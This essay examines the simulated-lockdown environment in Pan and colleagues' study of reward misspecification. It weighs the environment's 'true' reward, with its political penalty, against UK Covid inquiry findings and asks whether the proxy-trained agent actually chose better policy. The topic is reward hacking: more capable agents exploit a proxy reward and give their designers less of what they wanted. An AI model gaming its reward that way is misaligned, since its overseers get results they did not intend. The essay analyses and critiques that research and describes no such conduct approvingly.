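Radio Royal's *All four UK governments failed to appreciate scale of Covid pandemic threat* points out that the 23,000 figure comes from modelling. Nobody can observe the epidemic that an earlier lockdown would have produced. The government had already issued advice on 16 March, including on self-isolation. If the model gave too little weight to the precautions people took in the following week, it overstated the benefit of a legal order. The death figure also can't show whether the public would have obeyed a lockdown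 on 16 March as readily as it did a week later.

The estimate can still be compared with the political term. England has about 56 million people, so 23,000 deaths are about 0.4 per 1,000 residents. An unrestricted epidemic in the simulated town causes roughly 69 patient-days of critical illness per death. At that rate, the deaths from the delay correspond to about 28 patient-days in a town of 1,000, which would lower the true reward by 0.28.

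| Event in a town of 1,000 | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|
| Critical illness corresponding to a week's delay in England | −0.28 |
| One extra week at stage 4 | −0.70 |
| Raising the stage once with four people counted as ill | −0.40 |
| Raising the stage once with two people counted as ill | −3.60 |
| Raising the stage once with nobody counted as ill | −10.00 |

Even if the earlier lockdown had been no longer or stricter overall, the week's delay would still earn a higher true reward if acting sooner meant raising the stage just once with four people counted as ill. Few people who accept the inquiry's estimate would rank the delay higher. The conversion is rough, but it would have to understate the health gain by a factor of more than 35 for that gain to match the penalty for one increase with nobody counted as ill.

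The political term is only partly responsible. If starting earlier had only added a week at stage 4, the stage cost would have outweighed the health gain even under the apolitical proxy. This agrees with the earlier comparison based on $10 million per death.

The inquiry also found that Britain might have avoided a lockdown. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, this would have required voluntary steps before 16 March, such as social distancing and isolating people with symptoms and their households. The nearest equivalent in the simulator is stage 1. When nobody is counted as ill, the political term gives the same penalty of 10 for moving from stage 0 to stage 1 as for moving from stage 3 to stage 4, a full lockdown. The true reward therefore discourages the mild early measures that might make a lockdown unnecessary.

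Where the inquiry describes a loss of public confidence, it blames the conduct of those in charge. According to the BBC's *Lockdown could have been avoided*, the inquiry found that politicians and advisers who broke their own rules significantly increased the risk that other people would stop following the rules. Losing public consent in this way is politically damaging, but it has nothing to do with how many people were ill when the rules began.

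### Which reward deserves to be called true?

A critic could therefore argue that the proxy-trained agent found the better public policy, and that the true reward is the misspecified one because it gives an agent a strong reason to wait for a fifth case.

This is unusual among the environments in Pan and colleagues' study. Almost anyone would recognise the cars stuck on the ramp in the traffic simulator as a failure. In the diabetes simulator, which is closer to the lockdown case, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment for a patient who cannot easily afford the treatment and would choose the cheapest plan. A wealthier patient might prefer what the larger networks did, but the true reward clearly represents the poorer patient's interests. For the lockdown, Pan and colleagues do not say whether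 the political cost falls on residents, the health authorities or the government.

Defenders of the experiment can reply that none of this affects its main result. A testbed needs two different rewards and an agent that trains on one of them. If someone wants the true reward but trains on the proxy, a more capable agent can give them less of what they want. This would hold even if the political term were an arbitrary penalty unrelated to politics. It also doesn't matter that other people have different goals, since a reward can only be misspecified relative to what somebody wants. Omitting the political term is realistic too, since the designers' reward leaves it out.

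The reply is sound, but the same reasoning would apply to almost any stipulated reward. An experimenter could attach a heavy penalty to any side effect of a successful policy and call the result the true reward. An agent trained without the penalty would then appear to fail. Nothing suggests that Pan and colleagues chose their term this way, but their experiment can't show how often the rewards people write down conflict with what they want, because the experimenters chose both the proxy and the true reward.

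The choice of true reward also affects how to interpret proposed remedies, because a method that raises the true reward in the simulated town may do so by teaching the agent to lock down later. The penalty for departing from a base policy raises a similar problem, since that policy imitates real governments. If governments elsewhere locked down as late as the inquiry says Britain's did, the penalty pushes the agent towards locking down too late.

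One way to test whether the true reward reflects what people want would be to show them two simulated epidemics, one with an early lockdown and one with a late lockdown, and ask which they would rather live through. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used such comparisons in both of their studies, but none of the answers came from people, and in their 2026 paper they leave a study with human experts to future work.
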